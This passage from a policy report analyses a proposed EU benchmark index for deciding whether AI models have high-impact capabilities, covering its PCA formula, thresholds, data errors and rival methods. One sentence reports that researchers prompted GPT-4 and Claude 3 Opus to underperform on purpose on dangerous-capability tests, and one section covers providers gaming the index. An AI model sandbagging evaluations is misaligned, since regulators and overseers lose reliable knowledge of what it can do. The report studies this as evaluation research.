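The regulator would make the final decision on most of these and could, for instance, lower a benchmark's ceiling if some of its answer keys are wrong.

The citation and saturation rules conflict, because a benchmark needs time to collect citations and models improve in the meantime. HumanEval, a coding test, had the most citations of any benchmark in the study (5,561 by July 2025), but the researchers thought models had plausibly saturated it already. It still didn't count as saturated under their rule, because the three best scores in their data were 97.0%, 95.1% and 93.9%. A benchmark can therefore stop separating the leading models well before the rule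 removes it.

Public questions can end up in a model's training data, so the study suggests that the regulator could keep some test questions hidden or let providers access a private benchmark only through an API.

The proposed basket has six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Part used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer exam questions from many subjects, with ten options each | All |
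| GPQA-diamond | Answer science questions that can take an expert over 30 minutes | All |
| MATH-level-5 | Solve the hardest of five levels of mathematics problems | All |
| HumanEval | Write short programs | All |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix faults in real software, working as an agent | 50 of 500 tasks |
| MLE-bench | Carry out machine-learning engineering tasks, working as an agent | The "lite" version |

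The worked example uses only the first four. The researchers wanted to include at least one test of agents (models that use tools over many steps), but their published formula contains none.

### How principal component analysis combines the scores

Hobbhahn and colleagues combine the scores with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method that takes each test's weight from the data. If they added up percentages instead, someone would have to decide how much each test counts.

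Suppose four models take two tests (the scores are invented). To put the tests on the same scale, one subtracts the test's average from each score and divides by the test's standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from the average. Test X has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 22.4. Test Y has an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 15.8.

| Model | Test X | Test Y | X, standardised | Y, standardised | First component |
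| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G | 20 | 50 | −1.34 | −0.63 | −1.40 |
| H | 40 | 40 | −0.45 | −1.26 | −1.21 |
| J | 60 | 70 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| K | 80 | 80 | 1.34 | 1.26 | 1.84 |

On a graph of the standardised scores, with X on the horizontal axis and Y on the vertical, the four points run roughly from bottom left to top right, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on the other. PCA finds the line along which the points spread out most. A model's position along that line is its score on the first principal component.

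When scores on two standardised tests rise together, the line always runs at 45 degrees, and a model's position along it is 0.707 × X + 0.707 × Y. For model K that gives 0.707 × (1.34 + 1.26), or 1.84. The second component, at right angles to the first, is 0.707 × X − 0.707 × Y, which measures whether a model is better at one test than the other.

The first component keeps more information when the tests are more strongly correlated. The correlation here is 0.85, so the first component accounts for (1 + 0.85) / 2, or about 92%, of the total variation in the scores. If the tests were uncorrelated, it would account for only half, and replacing the two scores with one would lose the rest.

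Four benchmarks work the same way, except that the cloud has four dimensions. PCA looks for four weights, with squares that add up to 1, such that the weighted sum of the standardised scores varies as much as possible from model to model. (In matrix terms, the weights are the eigenvector of the correlation matrix with the largest eigenvalue.)

The idea of applying this to language models comes from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024). They ran PCA on the scores of 77 models on eight benchmarks. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together explained about 97%. The first was roughly a weighted average of all eight benchmarks, so they interpreted it as general capability. The second emphasized mathematics and coding, and the third mainly programming.

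Hobbhahn and colleagues got a weaker result, with their first three components explaining 69%, 18% and 6% of the variation. An index built from the first component alone leaves out almost a third of the variation between models, including most of what separates a specialist from an all-rounder with the same score.

### The formula

For each benchmark, the study subtracts the average score, divides by the standard deviation and multiplies by the PCA weight. Collecting the constants gives a formula that any provider can use, with scores written as fractions, so that 73.5% is 0.735:

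Index = 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 2.30 × MATH-level-5 + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

An average model in the data set scores about zero. A model that answered everything correctly would score 4.90, and one with no right answers would score −5.25.

GPQA-diamond seems to count far more than HumanEval, but that is mostly an effect of scale. PCA gave the four benchmarks nearly equal shares:

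| Benchmark | Share of the PCA weights | Standard deviation of the 33 scores | Multiplier in the formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.264 | 0.20 | 2.60 |
| GPQA-diamond | 0.251 | 0.15 | 3.27 |
| MATH-level-5 | 0.251 | 0.22 | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | 0.233 | 0.23 | 1.98 |

Scores on GPQA-diamond lie closer together, so a gain of one percentage point there is more unusual, and the formula rewards it more.

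Because the four benchmarks have nearly equal shares, the study also offers a simpler index, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each benchmark a quarter of the weight, or whatever share the regulator prefers. A plain average of the four scores gives GPT-4o 0.638 and places the same nine models at or above it as the PCA formula does. PCA therefore adds little here beyond a justification for equal weights.

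### Three models worked out by hand

These are the study's scores for three well-known models, put through the published formula:

| | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 × 0.735 = 1.911 | 2.60 × 0.763 = 1.984 | 2.60 × 0.732 = 1.903 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 × 0.439 = 1.436 | 3.27 × 0.551 = 1.802 | 3.27 × 0.359 = 1.174 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 × 0.476 = 1.095 | 2.30 × 0.662 = 1.523 | 2.30 × 0.452 = 1.040 |
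| HumanEval | 1.98 × 0.902 = 1.786 | 1.98 × 0.884 = 1.750 | 1.98 × 0.829 = 1.641 |
| Constant | −5.25 | −5.25 | −5.25 |
| Index by hand | 0.98 | 1.81 | 0.51 |
| Index in the study | 0.993 | 1.827 | 0.523 |

The results calculated by hand are all slightly too low because the published formula rounds its multipliers and constant to two decimals. An error of up to 0.005 in each is enough to explain the gaps.

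The threshold of 0.99 is GPT-4o's own index and has no other significance. With the rounded formula, GPT-4o scores 0.98 and falls below the threshold. A regulator would need to publish the formula with more decimals, or calculate the threshold with the rounded formula that providers use.

DeepSeek-V3 clears the threshold easily, and Llama 3.1 405B falls well short. The two models score almost the same on MMLU-Pro. The 1.30 gap between them comes mainly from GPQA-diamond (0.63) and MATH-level-5 (0.48).

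### Where the index and the compute presumption disagree

Under the 10^25 FLOP presumption, these two models swap places. Meta reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that pre-training the 405-billion-parameter Llama took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The usual estimate gives the same figure, since 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens is about 3.8 × 10^25.

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the figures needed to estimate the model's training compute. DeepSeek-V3 has a mixture-of-experts design, so it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Epoch AI multiplied 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion and got about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

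Epoch AI's table *Compute-intensive models* gives a higher figure, 4.56 × 10^24, calculated from hardware use. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours, each chip can do about 1.5 × 10^15 operations a second, and Epoch AI assumed that the chips ran at 30% of that speed. At 50%, the total would be 7.59 × 10^24. Reaching 10^25 would have required about 66%, and Epoch AI put the actual rate in pre-training at around 23%.

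So Llama took roughly 8 to 12 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 and has a much lower index. Other models in the study also end up on different sides of the two tests:

| Model | Index | Training compute (FLOP) | Reaches GPT-4o's index | Exceeds 10^25 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.83 | 3.3 to 4.6 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.11 | 7.9 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 3.8 × 10^25 (rough) | Yes | Yes |
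| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.52 | 3.8 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.49 | 1.6 × 10^25 (rough) | No | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.02 | 7.9 × 10^24 | No | No |

The rough compute figures are weak evidence because Epoch AI estimated them from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so Claude 3 Opus could be on either side of 10^25 FLOP. The figures for Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek-V3 come from published training details, so they don't have this problem.

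The Qwen result is less secure for a different reason. Its 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP covers only pre-training. Another 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP used for later training and generating private synthetic data would bring it up to the threshold.

OpenAI's small reasoning models may be a more striking case. Of all 33 models, o3-mini has the best index, at 3.11, and o1-mini is third, at 2.53. Epoch AI thinks both probably took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, given their size, though it has no figure for either.

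Ruan and colleagues offer an explanation for such disagreements. Within a single family of models, such as the different sizes of Llama 2, the first component rises almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The line differs between families because some developers turn compute into capability more efficiently than others. Compute is therefore a good guide for comparing models within a family but a poor one for comparing, say, a Llama model with a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek-V3 outperforms Llama 3 70B with about half the training compute, which Epoch AI likewise attributed to better algorithms.

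If the Commission used the index today, Meta could cite Llama's index value of 0.52 in a rebuttal, but it would have to explain its own claim that the model was close to the state of the art. DeepSeek-V3 would meet the capability condition without having triggered the presumption. Both conclusions depend on GPT-4o being the right reference model and on the scores being accurate.

### The three-step screening

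Running every test on every model would waste money, especially on models that are obviously too weak. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore suggest that a provider should stop as soon as its model fails a step:

1. Run MMLU-Pro. If the model scores below 65%, it doesn't have high-impact capabilities.
2. Run GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5. The cut-offs are 40% and 45%.
3. Run the remaining benchmarks and calculate the index.

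They call the percentages illustrative. The tests for agents are the most expensive, which is why they come last.

Of the 33 models in the study, 14 pass the first step and 11 also pass the second. Nine of those reach GPT-4o's index, while Mistral Large and Amazon's Nova Pro don't. The screening wouldn't have wrongly excluded any model, since no model that fails an early step has an index above the threshold.

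Llama 3.1 405B passes the first step with 73.2% and narrowly clears the mathematics cut-off with 45.2%. Its 35.9% on GPQA-diamond is below the 40% cut-off, so it drops out before its index is calculated. The second step could also be read as excluding only models that miss both cut-offs, in which case Llama would go on to the third step and fail there. But the study's summary says the screening excludes models that do poorly on individual benchmarks, which fits the stricter reading.

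Llama might have passed with another 198 questions of the same difficulty. GPQA-diamond has only 198 questions, so Llama's 35.9% is 71 right answers, and it needed 80 to reach 40%. The 95% margin of error on its score is 1.96 × √(0.359 × 0.641 / 198), or about 6.7 points, more than the 4.1 points by which it missed. A cut-off on a test this short should probably be a few points lower than the level the regulator cares about, because a model that fails it gets no further tests.

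### Test settings, and what went wrong with DeepSeek-R1

The study fixes the settings for the four question-and-answer benchmarks so that scores are comparable. The model gets no worked examples (a "zero-shot" prompt) and writes out its reasoning before it answers. The study sets the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's word choices, to 1. Testers run MMLU-Pro once and average three runs for each of the others.

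For the agent tests, the model gets a command line, a way to run Python code and a file editor. The aim is to compare models rather than to find the most that each can do, so the researchers didn't ask for the best possible setup. They suggest that the regulator could supply the whole test in a single open-source framework, such as the UK government's AI Security Institute's Inspect, which already covers most of the benchmarks in the basket.

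The settings do not specify a limit on the length of answers, and this omission spoiled the result for DeepSeek-R1. The model, which DeepSeek built by further training DeepSeek-V3 in reasoning, writes long chains of thought, and in the study it kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer. It scored 7.1% on GPQA-diamond, or 14 right answers out of 198, where blind guessing among four options would get about 50. Its index is −2.66, the third lowest of the 33 models, compared with 1.83 for DeepSeek-V3.

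DeepSeek-R1 was one of the strongest models of its day. Epoch AI judged it roughly on par with OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek had published results for both models on 11 benchmarks, and o1 was ahead on six of them. Epoch AI also estimated that R1 took about 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below the threshold for the compute presumption. A regulator who trusted this run would therefore have missed R1 on both benchmarks and compute.

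Hobbhahn and colleagues say openly that the R1 run was broken, and warn that there may be other cases they haven't spotted. At least three other rows in their data look wrong:

- QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, scored 80.5% on HumanEval but 1.5% on GPQA-diamond and 2.4% on MATH-level-5. It probably had the same problem as R1.
- Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, scored 73.3% on MATH-level-5, ahead of o1-preview at 73.0%. That can hardly be right.
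- Llama 2 13B scored zero on three of the four benchmarks.

The two Llama 2 models also have the same score on GPQA-diamond, 39.3%, which is the average of the other 31 models. The study used PCA to estimate a small number of missing scores, and these two are probably among them.

Bad rows also change other models' scores, because the formula's multipliers are calculated from the same data. Without the four suspicious rows, the standard deviation falls from 0.23 to 0.14 on HumanEval and from 0.20 to 0.12 on MMLU-Pro, so both tests would get much larger multipliers. If the four benchmarks kept roughly equal shares, Qwen2.5-72B, which is 0.115 ahead of GPT-4o in the published ranking, would be almost exactly level with it. The other models near the threshold would stay where they are.

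### How stable the ranking is

The researchers tested how much the ranking changes when the data change, using Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. The 33 models form 528 pairs. Tau is 1 if every pair is in the same order in both rankings, and each pair that swaps lowers it by 2/528, or about 0.004.

| Change to the data | Kendall's tau | Pairs that swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 points | 0.966 | 9 |
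| Random noise of 5 points | 0.913 | 23 |
| Random noise of 10 points | 0.818 | 48 |
| One benchmark removed | 0.913 to 0.932 | 18 to 23 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.799 to 0.883 | 31 to 53 |

The study gives two values for the largest noise, 0.7208 and 0.8182, without explanation. Only 0.8182 corresponds to a whole number of swapped pairs, so it is probably correct.

Dropping any single benchmark changes the ranking little. The ranking changes most when only GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5 are left. The researchers also removed models at random, repeating this 100 times for each number of models removed. Average tau was 0.999 with one model removed, 0.993 with ten, 0.978 with 20 and 0.813 with 30, which left only three models.

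Hobbhahn and colleagues conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes, but call their analysis preliminary. Their conclusion applies to the ranking as a whole. Other researchers have also found that a few common factors explain most differences between models. Ruan and colleagues cite Ilić, who found that one factor explained 85% of performance on two leaderboards, and Burnell and colleagues, who found that three factors explained 82% on another.

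A legal test has the narrower task of putting models near the threshold on the correct side of it. Kendall's tau gives a swap between two weak models the same weight as a swap between GPT-4o and the model below it. Mistral Large has an index of 0.942, only 0.051 below GPT-4o, and four more correct answers on GPQA-diamond, 87 instead of 83, would take it over the threshold. Random noise of 2.5 points, the mildest disturbance in the study, is about five questions on that test, which is enough to change Mistral Large's classification.

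A regulator could deal with this by asking for repeated runs and more questions near the threshold, or by treating models within a certain distance of the threshold as unresolved until it has looked at other evidence. Neither option appears in the study, though averaging over three runs removes some of the noise from its results.

### Stopping providers from failing on purpose

The study considers two ways a provider might deliberately get a low index. It could train the model to do badly, either in general or on the one benchmark where a low score would reduce the index most. Or it could leave the model unchanged and test it with poor prompts or tools.

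The proposed defences are:

- Providers may not train on the test questions, whether to raise or to lower the score. Statistical analysis or whistleblowers could expose those who do.
- The fixed settings leave little room for bad testing on the question-and-answer benchmarks. Agent tests leave more.
- If the regulator gets a substantially better result using the methods the provider says it used, the regulator's result counts.
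- Hidden test questions could reveal a model that does badly only on the public ones.
- A low score damages a provider's reputation with its customers.

The second defence is weaker because the listed settings don't include a limit on answer length. A provider of a reasoning model could choose a low limit, follow every listed setting and still report a score like R1's. Reputation is also a weaker deterrent than it seems, because a provider could advertise a high score from an elaborate setup and send the regulator a lower one from the plain setup the rules prescribe.

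The screening also makes cheating easier. DeepSeek could bring DeepSeek-V3's index below GPT-4o's by weakening the model only on GPQA-diamond, but it would have to cut that score from 55% to under 30%. To fail the screening, it would only need to lower the model's MMLU-Pro score from 76% to just below 65%, and the model would then skip every other test. A regulator could close this gap by running all the tests on a random sample of the models that fail the screening.

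### Updates every six months

The study recommends revising the test every six months. The regulator would replace saturated benchmarks, update the instructions for running the benchmarks, and move the threshold as the leading models improve. The threshold should fall between the weakest of the "most advanced" models and the strongest model outside that group. Some models would then fall below the new threshold, and it is unsettled whether a model can leave the class when others overtake it.

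The result depends most on the choice of reference model. With GPT-4o as the reference, nine of the 33 models have high-impact capabilities. With Claude 3 Opus, 14 would, and with o1-preview, only two. Hobbhahn and colleagues called GPT-4o an arbitrary choice as of February 2025, and wrote that by July o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic.

A threshold also can't carry over from one version of the test to the next. Because the formula measures each model against the average of the data set, adding ten stronger models would lower the index of every model already in it, even if their scores stayed the same. The regulator would have to recalculate the reference model's index whenever the data set changed, and a model with an index of 1.1 in January could have 0.6 in July.

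The researchers collected the 33 models' scores in early 2025 to show that the approach could work, and the strongest models of December 2026 are far ahead of all of them. The benchmarks are also out of date. In 2025 the study already described MMLU-Pro as possibly close to saturation, and o3-mini scored 95.2% on MATH-level-5. Leading models have since largely solved the four question-and-answer tests. OpenAI, which introduced SWE-bench Verified, said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of its problems in training and many of its tests rejected correct solutions.

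On the old basket, today's leading models would score close together near the top of the scale. A model with 95% on all four tests would have an index of 4.39 and one with 92% would have 4.09, and a few wrong answer keys could account for much of that gap. The method would still work with harder benchmarks, but the selection rules would make them difficult to include. Tests that still separate the strongest models tend to involve long tasks for agents, which are likely to cost more than $1,000 to run, and new tests have few citations. The study lets the regulator waive the citation rule and cut an expensive benchmark down to a sample, as it did with SWE-bench Verified, but each of the 50 tasks in that sample is worth two percentage points.

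## Would a benchmark test measure what the law means?

A regulator who classified a model by its benchmark index would first infer from the share of questions it answered correctly that it has the abilities those questions require. The regulator would then infer that those abilities together amount to a general level of capability, that this level matches that of the most advanced models, and that models at that level present systemic risk.

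Any of these steps can fail. The model may have memorised the answers, or it may do well on benchmarks but poorly on other tasks. The regulator may have compared it with the wrong leading models. The model may also be as capable as the leading models without being dangerous.

Some of the broadest criticism comes from the Commission's own scientists. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 100 studies, published between 2014 and 2024, of problems with benchmarks. All seven authors worked at the JRC, and three of them edited its capability-index study. In their own name, they advised policymakers to use benchmarks cautiously and examine the tests as closely as the models.

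### Nothing to check the score against

Nobody can check a benchmark for "high-impact capabilities" against a known value, the way engineers check a new thermometer in boiling water. The Act defines these capabilities by comparison with models it doesn't name, and researchers disagree about whether the term means general skills or dangerous ones.

Eriksson and colleagues found this problem across AI testing. They cite Raji and colleagues, who argued that many benchmarks don't measure what their designers claim, and that this is especially troubling when they claim to measure general ability. They also cite a study of four tests for social bias whose designers left terms such as "stereotype" undefined, which led to logical errors and conflicting interpretations.

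One reply is that the Act requires only a comparison, which people can make without agreeing on a definition. If very different tests put models in the same order, they probably measure something real in common. Hobbhahn and colleagues make this argument for their index, citing research in which machine-learning methods ranked similarly on different benchmarks. But that research used image-recognition tests, so it only indirectly supports ranking language models this way.

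Another reply is that lawmakers can settle the meaning themselves. People accept an age limit of 18 as a convention, so they don't object that it mismeasures adulthood. The Commission could likewise declare, by delegated act, that a certain index score counts as high-impact capabilities. That would answer the objection about meaning, but the convention would still have to serve its purpose. Under recital 111, the tests should be strong predictors of systemic risk, and a definition cannot settle whether they are.

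### When a high score doesn't show an ability

Even when the concept being tested is clear, a model can get a good score for the wrong reason. In one case from the review, a model identified collapsed lungs on X-rays very accurately, but it did so by detecting chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by over 20%.

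Memorisation can have the same effect. In 2023 GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems that appeared on Codeforces, a programming-contest website, before 5 September 2021. It solved none of the later ones, which suggests that it had seen the earlier ones in training.

Outsiders often can't spot such problems. Of 24 leading language-model benchmarks in one study, only four came with scripts for replicating the results, and at most ten had repeated runs or significance tests. Scores can also be deliberately lowered. Researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while maintaining their scores on harmless ones.

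A regulator could fix many of these faults with hidden questions, fixed settings, repeated runs and spot checks. The website Pulse-Z reports that a Commission spokesperson responded to the review by pointing to the AI Office's own evaluation capabilities and a €9 million tender for technical support. With these, the Commission may be able to run tests properly, but that doesn't show that the tests measure the right thing. Professional exams, for instance, consist of the kind of question that language models are good at, but Narayanan and Kapoor note in the review that answering bar exam questions isn't a lawyer's job.

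Benchmarks also become unreliable, as SWE-bench Verified did. OpenAI abandoned the test in February 2026 because of leaked problems and faulty grading, four months after the JRC published a proposed basket of benchmarks that included it. Even with the six-monthly updates that Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend, a regulator could have relied on a flawed test for months. Their saturation rule wouldn't necessarily have helped, since it depends only on how close the best scores are to the maximum.

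### One number for many abilities

The argument for a single index is that a few common factors explain most of the differences between language models. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect these factors to be much the same whichever benchmarks are used. They interpret the first factor as general capability, which is close to what the law seems meant to capture. They acknowledge that they haven't fully shown what this factor means, and that the result depends on which models and benchmarks are in the data.

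A model's place on this factor is a poor guide to its particular strengths. In the paper's data, o3-mini has the highest index and o1-preview the second highest, but o1-preview did better on the science questions, by 5.5 percentage points, and on the general exam questions, by 2.1. The index ranks o3-mini first mainly because it was 22 points ahead in mathematics. A regulator worried about chemical weapons might well give more weight to the science questions and rank o1-preview higher.

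The strongest criticism of such indices comes from the ADeLe Team, which developed a rival method called Annotated Demand Levels. Psychologists have long used similar statistics to find the main factors in human intelligence. The team argues that this works because human abilities change little from one generation to the next and because psychologists spent decades assembling a diverse set of tests, and that neither is true of AI.

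The method identifies abilities from differences between models, so it misses any ability that all of them have or that none of them has. If the regulator added a test of whether a model can copy itself to another computer, and all 33 models scored zero, the spread of scores on that test would also be zero. The index formula divides each score by that spread, so the regulator would have to leave the test out, and the index wouldn't register the first model that passed it.

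The team also points out that researchers disagree on the number of factors. Epoch AI found two, using mostly reasoning and mathematics tests, while earlier studies found one and three. The disagreement matters less for ranking models than for explaining their results, because a model far ahead on the main factor will be ahead on most of the tests anyway. But the other factors could determine whether a specialized model near the threshold crosses it.

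#### How ADeLe works

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) starts with the questions instead of the models, rating what each question demands on 18 scales. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long it takes, both of which can make it harder without requiring more ability. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above", with a description and three examples for every level.

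GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample of the questions and settled on common ratings. GPT-4o's agreement with those ratings averaged 0.86, on a measure where 0.7 counts as good.

To profile a model, testers run it on all the questions. For each scale, they keep the questions on which no other demand is higher and measure how the success rate falls as that scale's demand rises. The model's ability is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and got 62% of the relevant questions right. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions could push that score below 40%, but the ability estimate would stay at 4.3.

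The profiles can explain failures. For example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0 because its second ability is too low, even though its average ability of 2.25 is well above the average demand of 1.25. Unlike the index, the ability estimates also don't change when stronger models are added to the comparison.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need (2026)* describes how the same ratings can also show what a benchmark measures. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that the designers of 14 benchmarks claimed to test with those that the questions required. MMLU-Pro, one of the four benchmarks in the JRC index, got a validity score of 17%, and nine others got 0%. The standard seems very strict, though, because a test can mix several abilities and still be a useful predictor. One of the nine is the LSAT, which American law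 schools use to predict how well applicants will do.

ADeLe is also narrower, since version 1.0 covers only text. Zhou and colleagues completed it in early 2025, and the strongest model they profiled, OpenAI's o1, already exceeded the scales' top level on average in some areas. The team acknowledges that much stronger models have appeared since and has called for new versions. A regulator would need harder questions to use the method on today's leading models.

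#### ADeLe in the JRC's studies

*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a study published by the JRC, applies ADeLe to a different legal question under the AI Act, namely whether a model is general-purpose at all. It covers four broad abilities: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. A model could qualify through its average across them, or by reaching a set level in enough of them, for instance three out of four.

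They profiled 15 models and tried out different thresholds. The type of average hardly mattered, but the threshold mattered a great deal:

| Required average | Models that qualify |
| --- | --- |
| 3.5 | 8: o1, o1-mini, GPT-4o, two Llama models and three small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 |
| 4.0 | 4: o1, o1-mini and two of the distilled models |
| 4.5 | 1: o1 |

Burden and colleagues write that a threshold of 4.0 fits the intuitive idea of a general-purpose model and name GPT-4o as an example, but their table gives GPT-4o an average of 3.90. Llama 3.1 405B, which the law presumes to have high-impact capabilities, averages 3.73, so it wouldn't count as a general-purpose model under this threshold either. A distilled model with 14 billion parameters would qualify. The study leaves the choice of threshold to the authorities.

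To make the levels easier to interpret, Burden and colleagues suggest matching them to human performance, so that roughly one person in 1,000 can answer a level 3 question. Confirming a level 5 question directly would take about 100,000 people, which is impractical, so they propose extrapolating from easier questions or recruiting experts.

They also reject plain averages of accuracy across benchmarks, since benchmarks differ in difficulty. In the same JRC collection, Hobbhahn and colleagues offer such an average as a simpler version of their index. The objection is weaker there because every model takes the same tests, so a hard test lowers every model's score. The categorisation study isn't independent support for ADeLe, as all four of its authors worked on the original ADeLe paper.

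ADeLe could show the Commission the strengths and weaknesses of an uneven model more clearly than the index does. But the Commission would still have to decide whether a model that performs as well as the leading models in natural science but worse in reasoning "matches" them in the legal sense.

### Choosing the leaders

The index can't determine which models count as the "most advanced", so someone has to choose the reference model first. Hobbhahn and colleagues accept this and leave the choice to the authority.

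The index would make classification more consistent, because the authority would judge a few well-known models and the formula would apply the same standard to all the others. A critic could say that the index only makes a political decision look like a measurement. But laws contain many thresholds that somebody had to choose, including the 10^25 FLOP threshold, and choosing one openly is not a defect.

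The law limits this choice, however. Article 3(64) refers to the most advanced models, so the Commission would struggle to defend a reference model picked to keep its own workload manageable. Burden and colleagues suggest that policymakers could publish the reasons for their threshold, which would make the decision easier to challenge.

### Capable is not the same as dangerous

Hobbhahn and colleagues connect general capability with danger. They write that models trained at larger scale are more likely to develop new abilities, such as deception or strategic behaviour, which may carry systemic risk. They also concede that researchers still can't reliably predict a model's specific abilities from its scale, and that coding benchmarks wouldn't help assess biological capabilities.

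#### What the popular benchmarks cover

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) measured how far popular benchmarks test for the dangers that concern EU regulators. It took 13 capabilities and nine propensities (tendencies in a model's behaviour) from the EU's Code of Practice, then used an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to decide which of these 22 categories each of 194,955 questions from six benchmarks tested.

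To validate the method, human experts also classified 597 of the questions. The model's agreement with them, after correcting for chance, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 1 is perfect agreement. A question could count towards several categories.

| What the questions test | Number of questions |
| --- | --- |
| Tendency to hallucinate (make up facts) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
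| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Replicating or improving itself | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

Prandi and colleagues then grouped the categories under the Code's four main systemic risks. By their count, 88.2% of the questions are relevant to harmful manipulation, 1.7% to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, 0.8% to cyber offence and 0.4% to loss of control.

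The 88.2% figure is misleading because it adds up the categories, so it can count the same question more than once. Most of it consists of factual questions where a wrong answer counts as a hallucination, but a factual error, such as the wrong date for a battle, isn't manipulation. The raw totals are also inflated. The corpus has 115,700 questions from MMLU, a broad exam with only about 14,000 test questions, so most of them are apparently practice material.

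The gaps at the bottom of the table are more convincing, but the selection of benchmarks exaggerates some of them. Prandi and colleagues left out coding and mathematics tests because they considered them less relevant to safety. Coding skill is part of finding and exploiting software flaws, so the count of 31 questions on cyber capabilities probably understates what benchmarks can reveal about them. They also left out the confidential evaluations that developers commission from outside organisations, reasoning that the public can't use them to hold developers to account.

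The study doesn't refute the JRC index. None of the four benchmarks in the index's worked example was in the corpus, although MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU. The index is also meant to rank general ability, which it could do without any questions about weapons. But *Bench-2-CoP* does show that a regulator can't infer a model's dangers directly from its benchmark scores. If the index predicts systemic risk, it does so indirectly, because generally able models also turn out to be good at dangerous tasks.

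#### Adding safety benchmarks

Joaquin Vanschoren, one of the three authors of the index proposal, takes up this problem in a separate study for the JRC. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, argues that high capability doesn't necessarily mean high risk, and that a model behind the frontier can still help with a cyberattack. He recommends testing in two tiers:

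1. Every general-purpose model takes the relatively cheap capability tests, plus efficient tests for harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model that scores below the threshold and raises no red flags would normally need no further testing.
2. Models above the threshold, and any model intended for a high-risk field such as medical diagnosis, take more demanding tests for specific dangers, such as cyberattacks or weapons.

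He proposes to classify models on a "combination" of high general capabilities and demonstrated harmful tendencies, which he calls a dual trigger. He doesn't say whether a model would need both. If it did, the rule would be narrower than Article 51(1)(a), which mentions only capabilities. If either were enough, the Commission would have to designate the less capable models individually under point (b), and the requirement that systemic risk be specific to high-impact capabilities would be an obstacle.

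The available tests are also immature, as Vanschoren acknowledges. One survey lists 144 sets of safety tests, but many cover only a narrow issue. Many also contain questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. He considers cybersecurity testing fairly mature but thinks the tests for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage.

Some safety benchmarks would suit classification poorly because they measure a model's refusals rather than its capabilities. AILuminate, from the industry group MLCommons, tests how well a model resists prompts that try to draw out dangerous or illegal content. But a model that refuses may still have the knowledge to produce such content, and under the Commission's guidelines, safeguards don't count when a provider argues that its model presents no systemic risk. Tests of what a model can do with its refusals removed would fit the law better.

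Safety tests may also add less information than their names suggest. Eriksson and colleagues cite Ren and colleagues, who found that scores on many widely used safety benchmarks rise with general capability and warned that developers could pass off ordinary progress as progress on safety. These benchmarks include GPQA, one of the four in the JRC index. This is partly good for the index, because if scores on tests of dangerous abilities also closely followed general ability, a general index would predict danger reasonably well.

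### Is an imperfect proxy good enough?

The best argument for a benchmark test is that the alternatives have the same weakness. Nobody has shown that risk rises at 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission itself calls compute an imperfect proxy. Recital 111 applies the "strong predictors" standard to thresholds as well as benchmarks. Compute is also less direct evidence, since a regulator has to infer ability from the size of the training effort, while a benchmark at least records something the model did. Article 51(1), in the copy on ai-act-law.eu, requires only "appropriate" technical tools, not perfect ones.

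A fixed test is also easier to contest than an expert's overall impression. A provider can repeat it with the same questions and settings, and outside researchers can criticise its weights. Without a fixed test, benchmarks would still affect classification through rebuttals, where the Commission does not prescribe tests or settings. Most objections to an index apply at least as strongly to this use of benchmarks.

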